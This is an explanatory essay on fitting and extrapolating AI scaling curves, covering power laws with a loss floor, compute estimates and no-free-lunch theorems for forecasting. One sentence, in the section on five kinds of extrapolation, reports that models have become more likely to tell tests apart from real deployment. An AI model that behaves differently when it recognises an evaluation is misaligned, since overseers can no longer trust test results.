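# Extrapolating AI training and scaling curves: what no-free-lunch theorems rule out and what forecasts assume

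## Training curves, scaling curves and the forecasting problem

Extrapolating AI performance means measuring the performance of existing systems at several scales, fitting a curve to the measurements and using it to predict how a system that nobody has trained yet will perform. Developers do this before they pay for a large training run, and forecasters do it to estimate what AI will be able to do some years ahead. Some of these predictions have been very accurate, but all of them assume something about how the curve continues, because the measurements alone are compatible with any continuation. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory state this point mathematically.

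### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Most of these curves are for language models. A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers score the model on real text by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the loss, which training reduces. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 nats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that assigned them all equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

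N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues gave the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six.

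Multiplying parameters by training tokens by six gives a rough estimate of training compute in FLOP, which is good enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by this rule. For the older model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues reported 5.76 × 10²³. Two models trained with nearly the same compute can therefore differ fourfold in size, so "scale" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which quantity is growing.

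### Three curves and a trend

A training curve plots a model's performance against steps within one training run. For example, Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, and the training curve for one of those models plots its loss at each step.

A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples, with a new model trained at each size. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained new models on 0.1% of a dataset, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve more strictly as an expectation, meaning the loss on new data averaged over all possible training sets of a given size. In practice, researchers have a handful of runs per size, sometimes one, and the loss from a single training set can be far from the average.

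The literature uses these names inconsistently. Kaplan and colleagues call their within-run curves "learning curves", and Viering and Loog remark that much of the neural-network literature does the same. The difference matters for prediction because successive points on a training curve come from one model at different stages of training, whereas those on a learning curve come from different models.

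Each point on a scaling curve is the final result of a separate training run, and the horizontal axis can be parameters, data or compute. A formula fitted to the points is called a scaling law. A well-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots final loss against compute for a series of small models and extends the fitted curve to GPT-4.

Finally, some curves plot the scores of successive models, usually against date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The models come from different companies that use different data and methods, and the same report attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The trend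 over time combines the effects of all these changes, and nobody designed the series as an experiment to separate them.

### The power law with a floor

The usual formula for a scaling curve is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the curve L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α) to models of images, video and mathematics problems. L(C) is the loss at compute C, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, a floor that the curve approaches but never passes. The second term is the reducible loss, which more compute removes. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−α). Parameters or data can replace C, with different constants.

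Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data, so a smaller exponent α requires a larger increase. The factor is four for α = 0.5 and about a million for α = 0.05, roughly the value that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute in language models.

People often describe power laws as straight lines on log-log axes (axes on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor). This is true of the reducible loss. Move the floor to the left-hand side and take logarithms, and the result is

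log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log C

which is a line with slope −α. If one plots the total loss L instead, the slope at any point is −α · (L − L∞)/L. The fraction is the share of the loss that is still reducible. When the floor is zero the fraction is always one and the line is straight. With any positive floor the fraction shrinks as compute grows, so the curve bends and flattens.

Henighan and colleagues' fit for 8-by-8-pixel images has a floor of 3.12 nats and an exponent of 0.24 for model size. According to the formula, going from ten thousand parameters to a million and then to a hundred million cuts the reducible loss about threefold each time, from 0.31 to 0.10 to 0.034. The total loss falls by only 6% and then 2%, from 3.43 to 3.22 to 3.15. A straight line through the first two totals would predict too low a loss for the third.

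Far above the floor, though, the bend is hard to see, and then the measurements hold little information about where the floor is. Kaplan and colleagues fitted language-model losses with no floor at all (doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95) while noting that performance had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Henighan and colleagues found that even the largest language models of 2020 did not allow a meaningful estimate of the floor for text. Hoffmann and colleagues did put one in, in a formula with both model size and data:

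L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for the model's finite size, and the third is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens.

The meaning of the floor depends on what the experimenters held fixed. If model and data can both grow without limit, Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model. This assumes that an infinitely large model of this type could match the data exactly. If the model's size is fixed, the floor partly reflects the model's limited capacity. In the speech-recognition experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*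 (2025) uses the phrase "estimated irreducible loss" for the floor, which is itself an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

### The forecasting problem

A forecaster has values y₁, …, yₖ at scales x₁ < … < xₖ and wants the value at some larger scale x*. Forecasters usually choose a family of curves, find the member that best fits the known points, and evaluate it at x*. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) write the forecast for compute as the power law with a floor, with estimates in place of L∞, A and α. The three estimates come from the data, but the data don't determine which family to use. With only three pilot runs (small runs made to predict a larger one), the formula can usually pass through every point even if it is wrong, so a good fit does not show that the formula is right.

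If x* lies between two measured scales, the task is interpolation. This also requires an assumption, for instance that the curve has no abrupt changes between neighbouring points, but measurements on both sides limit how far a smooth curve can deviate. In extrapolation, x* lies beyond xₖ, with no measurements on the far side. Viering and Loog recommend treating both as prediction problems, by holding out some points of the curve and checking the fit against them.

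*Learning Curves* describes an early forecast of this kind. In the early 1990s, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth training for three weeks on 60,000 examples. They could not just pick the network that did best on a small sample, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples was no longer the best beyond 15,000. They therefore modelled how error changes as the training set grows. Error on new data falls towards a limit, and error on the training data rises towards the same limit. Assuming that both approach it at the same rate, half their sum estimates the limit, and their difference follows a straight line on log-log axes. From runs on up to 12,000 examples, they predicted that the new network's error at 60,000 would be less than half the old one's. They then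 ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

That was an extrapolation by a factor of five. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Even when the formula is right, an error in the exponent matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.005 and the curve is correct at the largest pilot run, the predicted reducible loss is off by less than 1% a factor of five beyond that run and by nearly 5% a factor of ten thousand beyond it. If the formula stops holding somewhere in between, this calculation does not bound the error.

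### From memory experiments to scaling laws

Viering and Loog trace learning curves back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions it took to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. His curves concern recall of the same material, while machine learning researchers mostly study performance on new cases. They took up the term in the late 1950s, including Frank Rosenblatt in his 1958 work on the perceptron, an early neural network. Later studies found power laws in single applications. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Banko and Brill on choosing between easily confused words and a 2016 study by Amodei and colleagues on speech recognition.

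Hestness and colleagues at Baidu then looked for the pattern in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech, using roughly 50 years' worth of processor time. In all four fields, they found a range over which error fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times the data at an exponent of 0.5, about seven times at 0.35 and some 20,000 times at 0.07. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper. Theory had roughly predicted the curve's form, but the exponent had to be measured. The power law also held only above a minimum amount of data. With fewer than about 25 images per class, image classifiers did hardly better than guessing.

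The Baidu paper proposed using such curves to plan data collection and computing capacity. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), used the fitted curves to estimate how much data would be needed to reach the error rates practitioners wanted. Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to model size and compute, and found trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They also derived a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more data, which Hoffmann and colleagues revised two years later.

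### Five inferences that often pass for one

"Extrapolating the curve" can refer to any of these:

- Predicting the rest of a training run from its beginning. The model, the data and the method stay the same, and only the number of steps grows.
- Predicting a large run from small ones. The large model is a different model, so the forecaster also assumes that the training recipe works as well at the new size.
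- Predicting a benchmark score from a loss. Here the quantity on the vertical axis changes. OpenAI needed a separate formula to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems.
- Predicting next year's models from this year's. That includes the effect of methods that nobody has invented yet.
- Predicting behaviour in use from behaviour in tests. Scale need not change at all, but the circumstances do, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment.

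Someone who claims that scaling laws show next year's model will automate some job has probably made four of the five extrapolations. Success with one is weak evidence for the others. OpenAI's accurate loss forecast is evidence that small runs can predict a large run's loss, at least within one company's carefully controlled series of models, but it is little evidence of how the finished model will behave with customers.

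Developers rely most on extrapolating from small training runs to large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a company usually knows its compute budget in advance and can afford to train a very large model only once, which rules out trial and error at full size. In *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) describe crucial training decisions as relying heavily on scaling laws. The researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), calls predictable scaling a powerful tool for driving investment, because teams can propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence in the outcome. Safety policies also need forecasts, because they have to cover models that do not exist yet. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how each company will manage risks as its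 models become more capable. OpenAI argued that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. Public forecasters look furthest ahead and have the least control over what changes in the meantime. For the period to 2030, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically, and the same past data is consistent with all three.

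## What the no-free-lunch theorems say about a partly observed curve

Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) and Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) proved the original no-free-lunch theorems, which are about supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program gets examples with the correct answers and must then answer new cases. Extending a curve has the same structure, with pilot runs as the examples and the large run as the new case.

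### Error outside the training set

Wolpert's setting has a finite set of inputs, a finite set of outputs and a target f, the function that gives the correct output for each input. The learner sees the correct outputs for some of the inputs (the training set, d) and produces a hypothesis h, a guess at the whole function. Any rule that turns training sets into hypotheses counts as a learning algorithm, even a bad one.

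Off-training-set error is the average error of h on the inputs outside the training set. A standard form, which Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives, is

C(f, h, d) = Σ π(q) · L(f(q), h(q)) / Σ π(q)

Both sums run over the inputs q that are not in d. The weight π(q) is the probability of meeting q, and L is the penalty for answering h(q) when the correct answer is f(q). Under zero-one loss, the simplest choice, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Learning theorists more often average over all inputs, which lets a learner do well partly by remembering its examples. Wolpert leaves the examples out to measure generalisation alone.

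Wolpert proved that, for zero-one loss and some similar penalties, the probability P(C | f, m) of error C given target f and m training examples, summed over every possible target, is the same for every algorithm. He also proved, for the same penalties, that if all targets are equally probable beforehand, then P(C | d), the distribution of the error given a particular training set d, is the same for every algorithm. Schaffer called his version a conservation law, because better-than-chance performance on some problems has to come with an equal amount of worse-than-chance performance on others.

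*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the idea of the proof for yes-or-no questions. For any problem on which a classifier does well, there is a second problem with the same training set but the opposite correct answer on every unseen input. The classifier gets the same examples and so gives the same answers, which are now wrong on the unseen inputs where they were right before. Every problem has such a counterpart, so the classifier's average accuracy on unseen inputs over all problems is what random guessing would achieve.

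### A three-day example

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Every morning someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction method assigns T or N to each of the seven possible pasts (the empty one, two of one day and four of two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods.

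Each of the 128 methods is right on all three days in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in the remaining one. Its error, the fraction of days it gets wrong, therefore averages 1/2 over the eight histories.

To see why, count each day's prediction as a hit or a miss. For a given method, each of the eight possible patterns, such as hit, miss, hit, matches exactly one of the eight histories. So whatever the method predicts, one history gives no misses, three give one miss, three give two and one gives three.

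One method predicts T on the first day and after that predicts whatever happened the day before. It is right every day on TTT and wrong every day on NTN. A second method also starts with T but then predicts the opposite of what happened the day before. It is right every day on TNT and wrong every day on NNN. Most people would trust the first method more, but only because they already expect breakfast to be much the same from one day to the next.

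### From breakfasts to curves

Schaffer and Wolpert wrote about labelled examples, but their argument also applies to performance curves. If the score at each of n scales can take one of q values, there are qⁿ possible curves. After a forecaster measures the first k scales, qⁿ⁻ᵏ curves still fit the measurements, and qⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of those have any given value at the next scale. That fraction is 1/q, whatever the measurements were. So if all curves are equally likely, every forecasting rule has a 1/q probability of predicting the next score correctly.

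In an invented example, a loss is recorded to two decimals and can lie anywhere from 2.00 to 3.99, so q is 200. Five pilot runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.40, 3.05, 2.80, 2.62 and 2.49. A power law with a floor fits these points very well and gives about 2.40 for a sixth run. Exactly 200 curves pass through the five points, one for each possible loss on the sixth run, including 2.40 and 3.99.

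The deeper reason is that the uniform prior, which makes all curves equally probable, cuts every connection between the seen and unseen parts. It gives each curve the probability q⁻ⁿ, which is a product of n separate factors of 1/q, one for each scale. Dividing the probability of the first k + 1 values by the probability of the first k gives

P(next value = v | first k values) = q⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ / q⁻ᵏ = 1/q

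and the measured values have dropped out. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, states the two-valued case: whatever proportion of past outcomes was positive, the probability that the next one is positive stays at one half. A million positives in a row would change nothing. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, equated this prior with a resolution "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

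This is a strange prior for a loss curve. In the example, only about one curve in 670 never rises from one scale to the next, and nearly all the others go up and down erratically.

So far a forecast has counted as right only if it hits the exact value. Forecasters usually care how far off they are, and by that measure algorithms are no longer equivalent. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that under quadratic loss, where the penalty is the square of the miss, some algorithms do better than others with no assumptions about the target. The same is true of absolute misses in the example. Under the uniform prior, someone who extends the trend to 2.40 is off by 0.68 on average, while someone who ignores the pilot runs and always answers 3.00, the middle of the range, is off by 0.50. However the forecast is scored, the value being forecast is independent of the pilot runs under a uniform prior,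 so the best answer is the same after them as before.

### The learner and the forecaster

The no-free-lunch theorems apply both to a neural network and to a forecaster predicting its performance, and arguments about AI progress easily confuse the two cases. The network learns from inputs such as images or passages of text, and the question is whether it will do well on inputs it has not seen. The forecaster is also a learner, but the inputs are scales and the target is the network's performance curve, so the question becomes whether the forecast will be right at a scale nobody has tried.

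Under a uniform prior over the network's targets, no network would beat chance on unseen cases, and more data would not help. The falling losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured are strong evidence that text is nothing like that, and that the networks' inductive bias (their preference for some generalisations over others) suits it. But the loss of a network whose bias suits text could keep falling for another four orders of magnitude or stop falling next year, so a forecaster who knows about its success so far still needs an assumption about what comes next. The theorems don't prove that neural networks must stop improving either, and someone who cites them for that is assuming something about the unseen part of the curve, just like someone who predicts steady progress.

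The choice of off-training-set error also matters far more to the forecaster than to someone training a network. A network's new cases usually come from the same source as its training examples. With a million examples and inputs made of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, the expected difference between off-training-set error and ordinary error is below about one in a million, according to a bound that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. Critics of Wolpert have argued that a test with no overlap between old and new cases has little relevance to machine learning, but the forecaster faces exactly that test. The large run is bigger than every pilot run, so it lies outside both the training set and the range that the training set came from.

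### Matching the method to the problems

If all methods tie on average over all problems, the ones that do well in practice must owe it to the problems that actually come up. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses this in a formula:

P(c | d) = Σ P(h | d) · P(f | d) · M(f, h)

The left-hand side is the probability of ending up with error c after seeing training set d, and the sum runs over all targets f and hypotheses h. P(h | d) describes the method, giving the probability that it produces hypothesis h from d. P(f | d) describes the world, giving the probability that the target is f given d. In the simplest case, M(f, h) is 1 if h would have error c on target f, and 0 otherwise. A sum like this is called an inner product of two lists of numbers, and Wolpert interprets it as a measure of how well the method is "aligned" with the world.

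For a curve and a forecast that has to be exactly right, the formula shrinks to

P(right) = Σ g(v) · p(v)

where g(v) is the probability that the forecaster names the value v and p(v) is the probability that v is what happens. Suppose progress can only slow, continue or accelerate, and a forecaster names these with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If their real probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the forecaster is right 52% of the time. If they are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it is 17%. With one third for each outcome the answer is one third, and it would be one third for any other forecaster as well, because the g(v) always add up to one.

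The match can be good even if nobody has written down the probabilities. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. He supposes that thousands of person-years of research have produced algorithms that suit the versions researchers care about, although nobody has specified their distribution. Something similar may be true of scaling formulas, which people have tried on many training runs. But people can try the formulas only on runs that exist, so the match beyond the largest run is untested.

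A good fit cannot replace the assumption either. Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot connect how well a method reproduces its training set with how well it does elsewhere. His 1996 paper shows that even when a method makes few errors on a large training set and is too inflexible to fit arbitrary patterns, one cannot conclude that its off-training-set error is probably small. A three-parameter curve that closely fits fifty pilot runs therefore supports a forecast only when combined with an assumption about how the unmeasured scales relate to the measured ones.

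### Cross-validation and its opposite

A natural response is to test the formula before trusting it. Someone with the five pilot runs above could fit a power law with a floor and one without to the first four runs, then see which comes closer on the fifth. The curve with a floor predicts about 2.49, which is the measured value, and the one without predicts about 2.38. Fitted to all five runs, they predict about 2.40 and 2.26 for the sixth, and nearly everyone would now choose 2.40.

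This is a simple form of cross-validation, which trains each candidate method on part of the data, scores it on the rest and keeps the best. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of candidates. One uses cross-validation, and the other uses anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the *largest* error on the held-out data. Since the list is fixed, each scientist follows a rule that maps a training set to a hypothesis. Both rules are therefore learning algorithms in Wolpert's sense, and the theorems apply to them. Across all targets, anti-cross-validation's wins against cross-validation equal its losses when both are weighted by their size.

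Wolpert grants that it is difficult to construct a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, and he can't imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He concludes that scientists share an assumption about which problems the world presents. They often argue about other assumptions, such as a preference for smooth functions or for few parameters, but nobody argues about this one, and according to Wolpert nobody has formalised it. He also notes that the theorems compare totals, and that one of two methods with equal totals can sometimes win by a wide margin on a single target without ever losing by as much. He speculates that such differences might one day justify cross-validation, but he has no proof.

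Choosing a curve family by its hold-out score also needs an assumption. Among the 200 curves through the five points, one has 2.40 at the sixth and one has 2.26, and the floor family's success on the fifth run does not change those counts. To prefer 2.40, the forecaster has to assume that the family that did best on the last step will do best on the next one. The general form of this assumption is that the theory that best predicts one new experiment will probably best predict another, and Wolpert's 2021 paper treats it as central to the scientific method. It is hard to do science without this assumption, but it is more doubtful in extrapolation than elsewhere because the held-out run is always smaller than the run being forecast.

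Checking whether hold-out scores have picked the right family in the past still relies on an assumption, because the check is itself a rule for getting from data to a forecast. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this point about modelling in general. It argues that any procedure for deciding whether a framework is adequate can have its own adequacy questioned. The paper treats this as a structural lesson that goes beyond the formal scope of the theorems, but the theorems apply directly to curves, since a fixed recipe for choosing a family and extending it is literally a learning algorithm. In a similar example from Wolpert, two professors, Smith and Jones, design competing algorithms, and Smith's have usually won so far. If all possible universes count equally, Jones's algorithms do better from now on in as many of them as Smith's do. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive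 Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) nevertheless defends relying on track records.

### Why forecasts can still be good, and why regularity is not enough

Forecasts can still be useful despite these theorems. The theorems limit what anyone can prove about a method without making assumptions, and Wolpert wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming all algorithms are equivalent in practice. OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss is consistent with the theorems because, in terms of the inner-product formula, the method suited the curve. The success rate of 1/q assumes that all curves are equally likely. Hardly anyone believes this, so 1/q is not an estimate of how often real forecasts come true.

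A prior can be very far from uniform and still not help a forecaster, so the regularity of the real world doesn't by itself make curve-fitting safe or the theorems irrelevant. Suppose every loss curve follows a perfect power law up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and beyond that point all q possible values are equally likely. The measured range is extremely orderly, yet every rule for forecasting the next value is still right 1/q of the time. Or suppose that in nine cases out of ten the loss at the next scale is exactly 0.10 above the fitted curve. That world is regular too, but anyone who extends the fitted curve is wrong at least nine times out of ten.

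Wolpert has a theorem that averages evenly over all possible priors instead of over targets, and again every algorithm performs equally well. If one method beats another under some set of priors, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. Wolpert concludes that saying the world is non-uniform gives no reason to prefer one algorithm unless one also says how it is non-uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging over priors is inconclusive, because one can just as well ask why all priors should count equally. Wolpert's own proof supports their objection, since the even average over all priors gives every target the same probability, which is the uniform prior again. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on the averaging, because the two imaginary worlds in the last paragraph are enough to establish it.

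Data can count against the uniform prior. If only one curve in 670 never rises, six steadily declining measured losses should persuade anyone who already considered regular curves a serious possibility that the uniform prior is wrong. But data can't decide between priors that agree on everything up to the largest pilot run. Someone who expects the power law to continue and someone who expects it to break at the next order of magnitude gave the same probability to every measurement so far, so those measurements don't favor either view.

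### The case against the uniform prior

Critics objected to the averaging early on. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that adding up performance over all targets, regardless of how probable each one is, makes sense only in a uniformly random universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald made the stronger claim that assuming a uniform prior means assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that all methods are equally good.

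They support this with a comparison. Empirical risk minimisation starts from a stated set of classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases. Then the expected error of the chosen classifier is at most

√(log |F| / 2n)

above that of the best classifier in the set, where |F| is the number of classifiers and n the number of examples. An opposite method, which picks the classifier with the *most* training errors, ends up within the same distance of the worst one. For a thousand classifiers and ten thousand examples the distance is about 0.02. These guarantees hold for every source of data, so they also hold under the uniform prior. Yet by Wolpert's theorem both methods then have an expected off-training-set error of one half.

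Off-training-set error and ordinary error are often nearly equal. When they are, both statements can be true only if the best and worst classifiers are almost equally bad. Under the uniform prior, the best of the thousand is wrong at least 48% of the time on average, and the worst at most 52%. So whenever the candidates do differ noticeably, picking the one with the fewest errors beats picking the one with the most.

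Wolpert and his critics also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In 1996 Wolpert placed it on anyone who uses a particular algorithm, and called the uniform prior "the average case". Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must first justify putting probabilities on whole learning situations at all, and then justify making them uniform. Few philosophers and statisticians still defend a uniform prior as a degree of belief. Treating it as a physical chance would require an account of the process that generates learning problems, and they don't find one in Wolpert's work. In 2021 Wolpert denied that he had ever meant either. He called it a category error to read assumptions about knowledge into the theorems, which use the uniform average only as a tool for comparing algorithms. This seems the better way to read them, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because counting the problems on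 which each method wins does not show that the two methods are equally good bets.

Much of what the no-free-lunch theorems establish holds without any prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald retain the claim that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. Textbook proofs often use the uniform average only as an intermediate step. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that a learner's error, averaged over all targets, is at least one quarter. The learner must therefore have an error of at least one quarter on some individual target, even though a perfect answer to that target exists. This conclusion doesn't require assuming that targets are equally likely.

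Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results for infinite sequences of zeros and ones, also without a prior. Any method for predicting the next digit is eventually always right on only countably many of the uncountably many sequences. Similarly, for any forecasting rule, we can construct a curve that differs from the rule's prediction at each new scale. The rule is always wrong on this curve, even though a rule made for the curve would predict it correctly. So every forecasting rule fails on some curves that another rule would have predicted, even if the forecaster rejects the uniform prior as absurd.

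### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a different view of what a learning method is. The theorems treat it as a function of the data alone, and such a function must have some bias built in. But many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is an explicit statement of which patterns the user considers possible. Empirical risk minimisation needs a set of classifiers, Bayesian learning needs a prior, and cross-validation needs a list of candidates. It makes little sense to ask whether such a method is justified in itself, but one can ask whether it makes good use of whatever model it is given.

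Cross-validation can often be proved to choose well from a list of candidates. For a simple form of it with m candidates and n examples, the expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(log m / n), which is about 0.05 with ten candidates and a thousand examples. Anti-cross-validation approaches the worst candidate in the same way. Cross-validation is therefore better relative to the list, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it misleading to call the two equally unjustified.

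Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type hold the unknown target fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas someone making a decision has one training set and doesn't know the target. His objection applies with some force to a forecaster who has a single series of pilot runs and can't afford another.

The proposal suits scaling laws in one respect, since the forecaster's model is usually just the power law with a floor, and anyone can see what it assumes. If that formula holds all the way to the large run and the noise is well behaved, fitting it to enough accurate pilot runs will give a good forecast. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that it is hard to separate the method from the model with neural networks themselves. A large network can represent almost any function, so the architecture alone hardly limits what it could learn, and the training procedure seems to steer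 it towards simple solutions in a way that nobody has fully characterised.

But the guarantees for empirical risk minimisation and cross-validation require the examples to be independent draws from the same source as the cases to come. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this condition can be relaxed a little, to sources whose statistics stay constant, but not much further. Extrapolation breaks the condition because the pilot runs are all smaller than the large run, so they are not a random sample from a range that includes it. The guarantee for a good hold-out score among the pilot runs therefore covers only other runs in the same range. For the large run, the forecaster has to assume that the formula still holds, which no hold-out test at small scale can establish.

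Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their reply leaves open David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of how past experience can support any expectation about the future. Showing that a method is good relative to a model does not show that the model is right. The reasons for choosing the model usually come from an earlier inference with its own assumptions, and tracing these justifications back soon leads to Hume's problem.

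The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that it does not follow that they all need the same one. A forecaster therefore only has to defend a claim such as that a power law which has held up to 10²² FLOP will hold to 10²⁴ with the same architecture, data and training recipe, rather than the uniformity of nature. One possible ground for such a claim is simplicity, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues for it as a universal bias. Another is the record of earlier extrapolations over a similar range.

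## Simplicity and track record as grounds for extrapolation

People who extrapolate a curve usually argue either that simple patterns are more likely to hold or that extrapolation has worked before. Researchers have turned both arguments into theorems that separate good forecasting methods from bad ones. But these theorems limit a forecaster's errors over a long series of predictions, while a developer planning one large training run cares about a single point on the curve.

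### Kolmogorov complexity and real data

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of flips. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can compute K in general, so researchers use upper bounds, such as the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it.

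Hardly any data is simple in this sense. At most one string of bits in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than itself, which for k = 20 is about one in 500,000. The uniform prior behind the no-free-lunch theorems therefore puts nearly all its weight on data without any pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is why nothing can learn under that prior, and they prove their own version of the theorem to show it. If the labels in a dataset are random, with high probability no classifier can fit them much better than guessing unless its description is nearly as long as the list of labels. By their formula, on a billion random yes-or-no labels, a network that compresses to a million bits could improve on guessing's loss of 0.69 nats per label by only about 0.0007.

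Real labels behave differently. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of tabular datasets and used each network to compress the labels. For most datasets, the compressed network plus the information needed to correct its mistakes took up far less space than the plain list of labels. In another experiment, they turned tables about subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. Such networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but in these images neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still did well on new rows, and a bound based on how much each trained network could be compressed explained most of their performance.

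Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences generated by small arithmetic expressions, which apply addition, multiplication and integer division to the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it. On inputs of 30 tokens, the probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

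GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters. Each network generated one sequence of ten binary symbols, and sequences that repeat a short pattern came up exponentially more often than others. In samples of 100,000 longer sequences from each source, those from both trained and untrained networks were simpler on average than those chosen uniformly at random.

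These experiments help explain why similar networks can learn from photographs, tables and text. But they are about how networks learn, and Goldblum and colleagues did not test whether the performance curves that forecasters extrapolate are simple. Repetition is also a narrow kind of simplicity, and an untrained network's tendency to produce repetitive output is little evidence that a power law will hold for another two orders of magnitude.

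### What an Occam prior changes

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. One can turn it into a prior by giving each hypothesis h a probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest description of h, so each extra bit halves the probability. Lattimore and Hutter argued in 2011 that learning algorithms no longer all perform equally well on average under this type of prior.

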